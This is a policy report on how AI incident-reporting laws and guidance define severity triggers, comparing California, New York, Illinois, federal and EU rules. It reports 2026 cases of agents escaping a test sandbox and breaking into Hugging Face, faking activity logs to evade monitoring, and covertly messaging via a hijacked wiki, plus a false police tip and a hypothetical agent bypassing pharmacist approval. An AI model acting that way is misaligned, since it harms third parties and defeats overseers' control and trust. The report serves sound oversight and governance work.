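# Observable external triggers for classifying the severity of AI incidents

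## What a severity classification decides and what makes a trigger observable

A severity classification sorts AI incidents by how serious they are. In this report, an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm or breaches a limit that someone set for the system. Examples include a chatbot recommending a dangerous dose and an agent (an AI system that takes actions by itself, such as running code or sending messages) leaving its test environment. Each level of the classification is a severity class, and a trigger is the condition that puts an incident into a class or makes it reportable.

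Much of this vocabulary comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out its levels of severity. An incident requires actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A serious incident involves a death or a grave form of the other harms. A disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a whole community or society. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) keeps the basic definition and builds a 29-item reporting framework on it.

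A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not, though usage varies widely. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as "hazards", outside the incident category, while Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count them as incidents. When comparing incident totals from two databases, it helps to check first whether each includes near misses.

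### What depends on the class

First, an incident's severity class determines whom the developer has to tell. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, covers reporting to affected parties, government and the public. It says some practices may apply only to incidents of a certain severity. The agencies leave severity scores to future work and advise each organisation to set up its own scoring for now, so a company that follows the guidance classifies its own incidents on a scale it wrote.

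At the bottom of a scale, the classification determines whether anyone outside hears of the event at all. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) built a scheme for international response with three outcomes: escalate, alert and discard. They ran ten incidents through it, and three ended in "discard".

A reporting deadline depends on how much time is allowed and when that time starts to run. The time allowed often varies with the severity class. Under the EU's AI Act, companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen for other serious incidents (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026).

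When a reporting clock starts can matter more than how long it runs. In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September, and the department heard about it in early October. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) uses this gap to show that such an episode involves several clocks. A fifteen-day clock starting at the tip would have expired by mid-August, while one starting at detection would have expired in October, at about the time the police were notified.

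A class can also determine what happens after the report arrives. Wei and Heim, who reviewed incident reporting in nine US industries from nuclear power to healthcare, list the recipient's options as sharing the information, disclosing it, auditing the company and taking regulatory action. A scheme's drafter can tie any of these to a class, and could reserve outside investigation or publicity for the high classes. Wei and Heim also found that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, since a firm that expects a fine is less willing to volunteer what went wrong.

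### From judgement to record

The trigger wordings below are ordered from those that rest entirely on an assessor's opinion to those that a clerk could almost apply.

| Wording of the trigger | What settles it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| "Significant harm" | An assessor's overall view | Which harms count, and how much of them |
| "Material loss" | An assessor's view of one quantity, money | How large a loss is material, and to whom |
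| "More than 100,000 clients affected" | A count | What "affected" means, and who can do the counting |
| "Admitted to hospital" | A dated entry in the hospital's files | Whether the AI system had anything to do with it |

The US guidance is near the top of this table. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, so classification depends heavily on how "significant" is interpreted. The phrase "serious harm to a person's health" in European law raises the same difficulty. Gomez and colleagues object that it assumes a measurable threshold of seriousness, which developers don't have. Perset and Aranda acknowledge this problem in their own severity ladder, calling the assessment of seriousness "highly context-dependent".

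An exact numerical threshold doesn't always make a trigger observable. The threshold of 100,000 affected clients comes from EU rules for financial firms, which Gomez and colleagues commend as measurable and graduated. But often only the firm can count its affected clients, so an outsider has to rely on the firm to say whether an incident crossed the threshold.

### Observable, verifiable, external

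People often use "observable" to cover three properties, though an event can have some of them without the others. An event is observable if someone can see it or its results. It is verifiable if a third party, such as a court, can establish from evidence that it happened. It is external if it happens outside the developer's systems and control.

Economists who study incomplete contracts often distinguish between what is observable and what is verifiable. A builder and a client may both know that the work is shoddy, but if neither can prove it to a judge, a clause that ties payment to quality is of little use. Severity triggers have the same weakness. Every engineer present may recognise a "serious loss of control" when it happens, but a regulator who arrives a month later may be unable to establish that it did.

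Whether an event is external is separate from whether it can be observed or verified. If an agent edits the file that sets its own permissions, the engineers can see the change, and an auditor can verify it if the company keeps tamper-resistant logs, which Hoefer lists among the practices in the US guidance. But nothing has happened outside the company. If a man becomes steadily more despondent over months of conversation with a chatbot, the harm is external and his family can observe it, but perhaps nobody can prove how it came about. The Philadelphia police received the tip in July, so an outside body held the evidence from the first day, but the department did not learn from Anthropic until October that a model was behind it.

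An observable external trigger is an event outside the developer's control that a third party can confirm from a record. The phrase has no established legal meaning. Deaths, hospital admissions and break-ins at other companies are the obvious candidates.

Such records rarely establish cause. A hospital file gives an admission date and a diagnosis but usually doesn't mention software. Gomez and colleagues make AI causation the first test in their scheme and assign confidence levels to the result. For psychological harm and mass-produced deepfakes, they found that nobody could determine, for a single interaction, whether the harm would have occurred without the AI. An external trigger therefore still requires some judgement, but less of it and on a narrower question.

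### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long debated this kind of choice, usually as one between rules and standards. A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule, while "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. The economic analysis in *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when the law gets its content. The drafter of a rule supplies the content before anyone acts, whereas an adjudicator supplies the content of a standard afterwards.

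Costs follow from the timing. Rules typically cost more to create, since someone has to work out the answers in advance. Standards cost more to use: people have to interpret them when deciding what to do, and adjudicators have to interpret them again when judging what was done. A break-even point follows. Write *D* for the extra cost of drafting the rule and *s* and *r* for the cost of classifying one incident under the standard and under the rule. The rule is cheaper overall once the number of incidents *n* satisfies

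*n* × (*s* − *r*) > *D*.

If the rule takes 200 more hours to write than the standard, and each classification takes ten hours under the standard and two under the rule, the rule makes up the extra writing time after 25 incidents. These figures are invented, but they suggest why a rule suits common events and may not be worth writing for a kind of failure that happens once a decade.

Kaplow also argues that when people can easily work out how a rule applies to what they are about to do, they are more likely to follow it than a standard whose content is decided later. For incident reporting, this matters most in the first hours, when a duty engineer with incomplete information has to decide whether to call the lawyers.

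Rules fit poorly when events vary. A rule covers some cases its drafter would have excluded and misses others the drafter would have included. AI makes this worse because the technology changes after the rule is written. Sidhu and colleagues note that a taxonomy organised by technique and written before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Kaplow also separates the choice between rule and standard from the choice between simple and complex. Both "any death" and a forty-line table of thresholds are rules. A drafter who finds a rule too crude can write a more detailed one before resorting to a standard such as "significant".

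### One incident under two triggers

Suppose a pharmacy chain uses an AI agent to draft refill reminders, which a pharmacist must approve. One Friday the agent bypasses the approval step and texts 1,800 patients, telling them to stop taking their blood-pressure tablets until further notice. Staff notice after 36 hours and send a correction. Over the following week, nine recipients go into hospital. One of them, a 74-year-old woman with dangerously high blood pressure, tells the doctors she stopped taking her tablets because of the text. She goes home after two nights.

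Suppose developers must report "significant harm to health". An AI agent gets past its only human check and tells 1,800 people to stop taking a prescribed drug. Staff correct the error within two days, and one patient has a short hospital stay and recovers fully. The developer's safety officer focuses on the quick correction and the patient's recovery, and concludes that the harm was not significant. An official at the health regulator concludes that it was, because the agent got past the check and reached so many people. Both are honest and agree on the facts, but they differ over whether one patient is enough and whether to weigh the harm that occurred or the harm that could have. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI incidents, hosts several classification systems on the assumption, as Sidhu and colleagues report, that reasonable parties may classify the same incident differently.

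If a rule replaced the standard and required the developer to report when a hospital admits any recipient within seven days, both readers would count nine admissions and agree that the incident is reportable.

The rule produces that agreement, but it also causes false alarms, which are minor incidents that a trigger wrongly catches. If one in five such patients goes into hospital in an ordinary year, about seven of the 1,800 will do so in any given week (1,800 × 0.2 ÷ 52), whether or not they get a text. The rule would therefore have required a report even if the message had only got a branch's opening hours wrong. The drafter can narrow the wording to admissions "for a condition that the message concerned". This brings back some judgement, but the doctor who wrote the diagnosis will have made most of it, probably before anyone had thought of classifying an AI incident.

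If staff had caught the error after ten minutes and no patient had skipped a tablet, the agent would have failed in exactly the same way, but no hospital would have anything to record. Someone who thinks an agent slipping past a pharmacist is serious in itself will call this a miss, meaning a serious incident that no trigger catches, while someone who thinks only injury is serious will call it a near miss that the rule correctly excludes. Counting misses therefore requires first deciding what the scheme is for, and two people who haven't agreed on that can score the same trigger differently.

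In practice, a drafter who reduces one kind of error usually increases the other. Lower thresholds bring in more minor events, and Sidhu and colleagues warn of the overhead of checking large volumes of alerts by hand. Higher thresholds miss serious harm. Gomez and colleagues used a five-level scale and required level 4 for severity. They found that neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm from chatbots got past level 3 in any single category of harm, although regulators had clearly treated both as severe. Their scheme escalated the two cases only because another criterion allowed assessors to judge related events together.

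### Who is better placed to grade

The case for letting developers grade severity starts with their access to information. Kolt and Brass observe in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that the organisations building advanced systems have significant access to safety-relevant information about them. Developers hold the logs and are the most likely to understand what failed and whether it could happen again on a larger scale. For some events, including near misses inside a laboratory, they are the only witnesses. If a model helps a user with a weapon, or a thief copies the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the developer may see it happen, while any harm comes later and somewhere else. Gomez and colleagues use such cases to argue for pre-harm triggers, which a dangerous event meets before anyone has confirmed an injury. A scheme that required a hospital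 record would classify these events too late.

However, outsiders also have information. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. They add that detecting some diffuse harms depends entirely on the individuals affected. Older industries also learn of incidents from many sources. Wei and Heim report that most records of wildlife striking aircraft in the US come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute, and air traffic staff alone supplied 7% of the reports and added detail to another 7%. Reports of pesticide incidents come from sources including poison control centres, doctors and laboratories.

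The other argument for relying on outsiders is that they have less reason to grade an incident low. A developer that grades its own incident also decides how much trouble it is in, and Hoefer points out that a candid report could be as valuable to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as to an engineer. Outsiders are not necessarily neutral, since an injured customer's lawyer would prefer a high grade. A hospital admission or a death certificate is a strong trigger because the person who makes the record usually has no stake in the AI incident's grade.

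## How current AI rules define a serious incident

Most of the triggers that legislators have written for AI so far include deaths or injuries, but rarely as the only condition. The rules usually also require that someone had stolen the model's weights or that the developer had lost control of the model. A coroner can confirm a death, but the developer may be the only one who can confirm the theft or loss of control.

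California enacted the first of these laws in September 2025. New York and Illinois then copied its triggers almost word for word, and a federal bill uses an edited version of the same text.

### California's four triggers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers companies that train "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The bill lists four kinds of incident, two of which depend on another term it defines, "catastrophic risk".

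A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
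- evading the control of its developer or user.

Outsiders can check the numerical thresholds. Death certificates can show that 51 people died, and insurers can eventually estimate the damage, which doesn't include a fall in the developer's share price. The wording around the numbers is much less precise, and the phrase "single incident" excludes many cases. If a chatbot gave the same bad medical advice to 60 people in separate conversations and all of them died, a lawyer would struggle to argue that this was one incident, and mistaken medical advice isn't on the list of covered conduct anyway.

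The theft trigger applies when someone accesses, changes or copies a model's weights without authorisation, and this "results in death or bodily injury". The injury doesn't have to be serious, so a broken wrist would count. It can be hard to link the injury or death to the theft. For example, a criminal group might copy the weights in March, remove the model's safety training over the summer, and use the model in November to shut down a hospital's computers, causing a patient's death. The developer may know about the theft, and the hospital would know about the death, but perhaps only the group would know that they are connected. The developer would have nothing to report under this clause in March, because nobody had been hurt, and would still have nothing to report in November unless somebody found the connection.

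SB 53's whistleblower provisions use a slightly wider version of this trigger, in which property damage is enough. This version helps determine which employees the provisions protect, but it doesn't add to what the developer must report.

The mass-harm trigger is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". This clearly requires actual harm, but how much is uncertain. On one reading, the catastrophe itself must happen, with more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than $1 billion lost. On the other, any harm is enough if it came from a risk that could have caused a catastrophe of that size. If an unsupervised model attacks a city's water treatment plant and three people die before the operators switch to manual control, the developer must report under the second reading but arguably not under the first, which gives it an incentive to adopt the first.

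SB 53's loss-of-control trigger applies when losing control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury, but the law doesn't define "loss of control". In the pharmacy example from the previous section, an agent got past the pharmacist who was supposed to approve its messages, and a woman who stopped taking her tablets ended up in hospital with dangerously high blood pressure. If the agent ran on a frontier model, this incident might meet the trigger. The pharmacy chain had lost control of the agent in an ordinary sense, although staff could presumably have switched it off at any time. The woman's condition is probably a bodily injury, but someone could dispute that too. The duty to report falls on the company that trained the model, which might never hear about the incident.

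The deception trigger is the only one that doesn't require any harm. It covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, so a model that edits its activity log to hide its use of a forbidden tool might qualify. The behaviour must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, though deception that appears unexpectedly during a test of, say, coding ability would still seem to count. The behaviour must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which requires the assessor to forecast harm against the same thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion. This trigger is the furthest of the four from an observable external one, because nobody outside the company can see that the model edited the log, and even the company can't measure the increase in risk with any precision.

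### Clocks and penalties in California

A developer has 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident" to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The 24-hour rule applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents, although it seems meant to cover dangers that haven't yet hurt anyone. Theft of model weights and loss of control qualify only once someone has been injured. Suppose a developer learns that a group planning an attack has stolen its weights. On a literal reading, SB 53 sets no reporting deadline until someone is hurt. A sensible company would call the police anyway, and other laws may require it to.

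The short report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model. It doesn't include a severity grade, because the law in effect has one class of incident, plus faster reporting for imminent danger. Members of the public can also file reports. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. Making that review optional is odd in a scheme that relies heavily on facts inside the company, since a victim's report is one of the few ways the office could learn of an incident that the developer missed or graded too low.

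A large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Large developers are those with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one unreported incident is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them.

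The California Legislature told the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, and to aim for ones that are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". An outsider should therefore be able to tell whether the law applies to a company, but the legislature didn't ask for outsiders to be able to verify whether an incident has happened.

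### New York and Illinois: the same triggers, less time

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same four triggers, so the points above about broken wrists and edited logs also apply to them. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to summaries by the law firms Wiley (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*) and Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

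The main change Illinois and New York made is to the reporting deadline. They allow 72 hours, where California allows 15 days, and they also changed when that period starts. In Illinois, it starts when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. New York uses the same phrase but adds an alternative starting point, a "determination" that an incident has occurred.

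Suppose an engineer sees on a Monday that a model has been hiding its actions from the monitoring system, and the company's lawyers conclude eleven days later that this is a critical safety incident. A California developer could argue that it discovered the incident only when the lawyers reached their conclusion. In Illinois, the reporting deadline would depend on what the company knew on the Monday, which an investigator can reconstruct from messages and logs. New York's law gives two starting points for the deadline, joined by "or", and doesn't specify which one governs when they differ.

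The states also differ in who receives the report and in the penalty for failing to report. New York developers report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and a large developer that fails to report risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois developers report to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General.

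From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor will check compliance with the act's section on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they manage catastrophic risk. These frameworks must cover how the developer identifies critical safety incidents, so an auditor could object to a bad classification process. The audit doesn't cover the duty to report incidents, which is in a different section.

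### The federal bill removes the injury requirement

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, adapts California's list but no longer requires theft or loss of control to result in death or bodily injury. The deception trigger never required harm. As a result, only one of the bill's four triggers, mass harm, requires actual harm.

These are pre-harm triggers, so they close the gap in the stolen-weights example. The developer would have to report the March theft within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe it had happened. If the theft posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency.

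They would also cover many more events. "Unauthorized access" to weights has no minimum scale, so it plausibly includes a contractor who opens a weights file the day after her permission expires. The bill leaves "loss of control" undefined, as the states do, but the states also require an injury, which limits the effect of the vague term. Without that requirement, whether an event must be reported depends on how the developer reads the term. An agent that leaves its test environment and breaks into another company has surely escaped its developer's control. It is less clear whether an agent has done so if it tries a forbidden command, succeeds, and stops when a monitor intervenes four seconds later. One developer might report dozens of these less clear cases a month and another none, and both could defend their reading. The bill's exception for evaluations applies only to deception, so a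 developer would still have to report an escape that happened during a test.

Removing injury from the trigger also removes the part that an outsider could most easily confirm. A regulator can look for a death certificate, but an improper login to a weights server leaves no equivalent public record. Outsiders will sometimes know about an incident, for example if the weights appear on a file-sharing site or an agent leaves traces in a victim's network. Otherwise the bill depends on the developer to detect the incident and report it honestly. Learning about thefts before they cause casualties may well justify making outside verification harder.

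One smaller edit, by contrast, makes the definition easier to check. California's definition of catastrophic risk refers to "expert-level assistance" with a weapon, while the bill refers to assistance "that is not publicly available". It takes an expert to judge whether assistance is expert-level, but a non-expert can at least start checking whether information is public by searching a good library.

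The penalties are heavier too. The maximum is again $1 million per violation, but each day counts as a separate violation, so a developer that reports 30 days late could in principle owe $30 million. The penalty applies to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

The bill adds a higher class for "imminent catastrophic risk", which it defines as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, the Secretary of Commerce could then suspend a model's development or use after making a written finding. This test relies on judgement and requires no external event, but the government makes that judgement, and the Secretary would have to justify it at a hearing if the developer asked for one.

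According to the same summary, the bill would also override state rules on incident reporting, and it names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The bill was still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September 2026, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *US HB9925*. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor. Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

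### Voluntary federal guidance

In the meantime, federal policy relies on voluntary measures. According to Lau and colleagues, these include an accord on frontier model safety that leading AI executives signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA issued more detailed guidance for companies that train or test highly capable agents, which the agencies call "super intelligence" (SI) agents.

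Its central term, the control incident, requires no harm and no outside victim. The definition uses the vague word "significant". It also refers to an agent's uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's "explicit or implicit" policies, and "implicit" is vague too. An auditor can check a log against a written policy, but an implicit policy exists mainly in the minds of people whom the incident would embarrass, and they can sincerely disagree afterwards about whether an incident occurred.

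The agencies don't count an action as "uninstructed" if an adversary told the agent to take it. If an attacker hides instructions in a web page and an agent that reads the page transfers money to the attacker, the theft is a cybersecurity incident. The same transfer may be a control incident if the agent made it because it misunderstood its task. The bank records would look the same in both cases, so classifying the event requires working out why the agent acted. That usually means reading the agent's logs, which belong to the operator.

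The guidance is broader than ordinary cybersecurity rules in other ways. The agencies give examples such as an agent moving physical machinery, contacting outsiders or making financial transactions without authorisation. They also define a near miss as an event that stopped short of a control incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. Foreseeability is familiar in law but awkward to apply to agents. If an agent probes a security control and fails to get through, engineers will disagree about whether that was a near miss, depending on how much they trust the control.

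The agencies say severity can depend on the actions the agent took and the degree of impact on internal or external systems, but they don't weight these two factors. Each company sets its own scoring for now, so two companies could follow the guidance and still grade the same incident differently. The agencies also advise companies to set up channels for affected third parties to report incidents to them, which would have been useful in the pharmacy case.

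### The European Union starts from the result

American drafters mostly begin with something the model or a thief did and, in the state laws, add an injury. The EU's AI Act begins with the injury. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
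- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Most of these leave a record outside the company. Death is the clearest because nobody has to judge whether it is "serious", whereas other harm does have to be "serious" and, as noted earlier, that word has no set threshold. Read literally, "serious and irreversible" disruption could exclude a three-day blackout, because engineers nearly always restore power eventually. The rights clause doesn't require an injury, but it requires a legal conclusion, which a court might take years to reach. A company whose hiring software rejects older applicants may have to decide for itself, within days, whether it has broken discrimination law.

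The word "indirectly" extends the definition to cases where a person's decision comes between the AI system's output and the harm. The European Commission's draft guidance on reporting serious incidents, published in September 2025, gives a medical example in which an AI system misreads a scan, a doctor relies on the result, and the treatment harms the patient. The system still counts as an indirect cause, even though the doctor chose the treatment. That seems right, since people often use AI systems to inform decisions, but someone then has to judge whether the doctor would have chosen the same treatment without the software.

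Article 73 sets the two, ten and fifteen-day deadlines described earlier for companies that provide "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. The two-day limit also covers widespread infringements. Each deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of the incident, but within that time the company must report as soon as it has enough evidence of a causal link. For a death, suspicion is enough. For other serious incidents, the company must have established the link or a "reasonable likelihood" of one. This is a sensible way to handle uncertain causation, because companies need less evidence about the cause when the result is worse and easier to verify.

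These deadlines barely apply yet because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems. The rules are now due to take effect in December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys.

The act places a separate duty on developers of the largest general-purpose models, which it treats as posing "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires these developers to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", but doesn't set a deadline in days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that developers can sign to show compliance, does. It keeps the deadlines of two, ten and fifteen days and adds one of five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, which Article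 3(49) doesn't mention. These breaches include theft of a model's weights and a model copying its own weights out of the company.

This is close to the FRONTIER Act's theft trigger, but it adds the word "serious". That word reduces false alarms from expired passwords, but it again leaves the developer to decide what is serious. The clock starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. Even the best external evidence, such as a death in the public record, may therefore exist for months before someone connects it to the model and the clock starts.

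### The triggers side by side

The table leaves out the 24-hour duties for imminent danger. "State laws" means those of California, New York and Illinois, with California's deadline first.

| Trigger | Must harm have happened? | Who can see that it is met | Words that call for judgement | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws: theft of or tampering with weights | Yes, death or any bodily injury | Developer sees the theft, a hospital or coroner the injury; perhaps nobody sees the link | "results in" | 15 days; 72 hours |
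| State laws: loss of control | Yes, death or any bodily injury | Developer or user sees the failure, a hospital or coroner the injury | "loss of control", "causing" | 15 days; 72 hours |
| State laws and FRONTIER Act: mass harm | Yes, though the amount is unclear | Outsiders can count deaths and damage; the model's part needs logs | "foreseeable", "material", "meaningful" | 15 days; 72 hours (FRONTIER Act: 72 hours) |
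| State laws and FRONTIER Act: deception of the developer | No | Developer | "deceptive techniques", "materially increased" | 15 days; 72 hours (FRONTIER Act: 72 hours) |
| FRONTIER Act: theft of or tampering with weights | No | Developer, or anyone if the weights appear online | "unauthorized", in marginal cases | 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act: loss of control | No | Developer, and sometimes a victim | "loss of control" | 72 hours |
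| EU AI Act: death | Yes | Doctors and registrars; the cause needs logs | "indirectly" | 10 days |
| EU AI Act: harm to health, property or the environment | Yes | Hospitals, owners, environmental agencies | "serious", "indirectly" | 15 days |
| EU AI Act: critical infrastructure | Yes | The infrastructure's operator and its customers | "serious and irreversible" | 2 days |
| EU AI Act: fundamental rights | A breach of law, with or without injury | Courts and regulators, often late | Whether the law was broken | 15 days, or 2 if widespread |
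| EU code: cybersecurity breach | No | Developer, or the victim of an attack | "serious" | 5 days |
| US guidance: control incident | No | Operator, and sometimes a victim | "significant", "implicit", "uninstructed" | Voluntary |
| US guidance: near miss | No | Operator | "reasonably foreseeable" | Voluntary |

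## How the definitions fared in the agent incidents of 2026

The first big case for California's reporting law became public in July 2026, about six months after the law took effect. OpenAI agents had broken into another company. Over the next three months, further cases came out in which models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta had acted on outside systems without permission. Nobody is known to have been hurt in any of these cases, which made them a hard test for laws that mostly require an injury before they apply.

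### The break-in at Hugging Face

During an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* summarises the damage described in OpenAI's technical report. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into customer accounts at two other services.

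Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to detect the intrusion. It shut the intrusion down and published a notice on 16 July, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing some days later. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, published a notice about the case on 24 July, so OpenAI had gone public by then, at most eight days after Hugging Face.

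OpenAI's staff had seen earlier signs and graded them low. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, and the on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. A month earlier, another internal team had seen agents going online when they weren't allowed to. OpenAI conceded in its report that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. Hugging Face's notice came 19 days after the alert.

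Eight days before the alert, another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website. The on-call staff could not take this external event into account because nobody at OpenAI had noticed it yet.

Outsiders can't easily judge whether the decision on 27 June was reasonable. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the incident. But Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the company limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem.

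### California: below the threshold

At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Snow's conclusion is hard to dispute for three of the law's four triggers. OpenAI had clearly lost control of its agents, but nobody was injured, so the loss-of-control trigger does not apply. The theft and mass-harm triggers do not apply either.

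The deception trigger is less clear. METR found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks a lot like using deceptive techniques to get around the developer's monitoring. KQED explains the outcome partly by saying that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But that exclusion applies only to the deception trigger and only to evaluations designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI's evaluation measured hacking.

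The remaining question is whether the agents' behaviour demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which seems like some evidence that it did. A sceptic could answer that they were trying to steal the answers to a test and that the worst result was having to clean up afterwards. The law gives no way to decide between these views, and an official who wanted to avoid the argument could reasonably conclude that the threshold hadn't been met.

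The spokesperson's reply has some merit. AI companies deal with phishing emails and stolen passwords like everyone else, and an emergency office that received a report about each one would soon stop reading them. But the AI company is the target in those incidents, while here its model was the attacker. Hoefer finds the same distinction in the federal guidance, which treats an AI system as the source of a control incident and a computer system or information as the target of a cybersecurity incident. A drafter could separate the two without the word "significant" by asking whose system was entered and whose software entered it.

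Other officials acted without a trigger. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation, and Alabama's Attorney General subpoenaed OpenAI. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, raised the broader worry that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### The EU: reported, but was it reportable?

OpenAI also notified the EU's AI Office. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), the Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Whether OpenAI had to report the break-in at all is disputed for two unrelated reasons.

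Fischer and Presta say the AI Act's definition of a serious incident arguably doesn't cover this incident, because the incident caused none of the harms the definition lists. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, which would cover this one, but its guidance isn't binding.

Fischer and Presta cite a legal analysis in support of this doubt. But *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable and that future ones may not be. Much again depends on how "serious" is interpreted. Hugging Face had to deal with intruders on 41 servers, which one lawyer might call serious harm to property and another might not.

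The other reason concerns whether the model had been released. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the duty to report under Article 55 begins once a company has placed a model on the market. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model it never released. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, and its involvement might be enough to trigger the duty if it was already on the market. Otherwise, whether a break-in is reportable would depend on the developer's release schedule, which the victim can't see and which doesn't affect the damage.

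OpenAI's decision to report doesn't settle either point. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a cautious company might report an event it believes the law doesn't cover. The AI Office's investigation may produce an answer. However, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance think tank GovAI, notes that EU law doesn't require an independent outside investigation of such incidents.

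### The German wiki

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to leave messages for one another, writing about 18,000 posts over two months. According to *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the agents had ordinary web search tasks at the time.

Outside researchers were the first to tell the public about the takeover, but it's less clear who noticed it first. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's monitoring missed it, but that the company's leaders knew about it weeks before they said anything. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI knew even before the Hugging Face break-in, partly because visitors from OpenAI's internet addresses came to the wiki just before the activity stopped. The visits are some evidence for this, but the visitors could have been other agents rather than engineers.

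OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September, after a news report linked it to the company, and agreed that such incidents needed more openness (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). The company called the episode a case of misalignment, meaning that the agents had behaved in ways their developer didn't intend.

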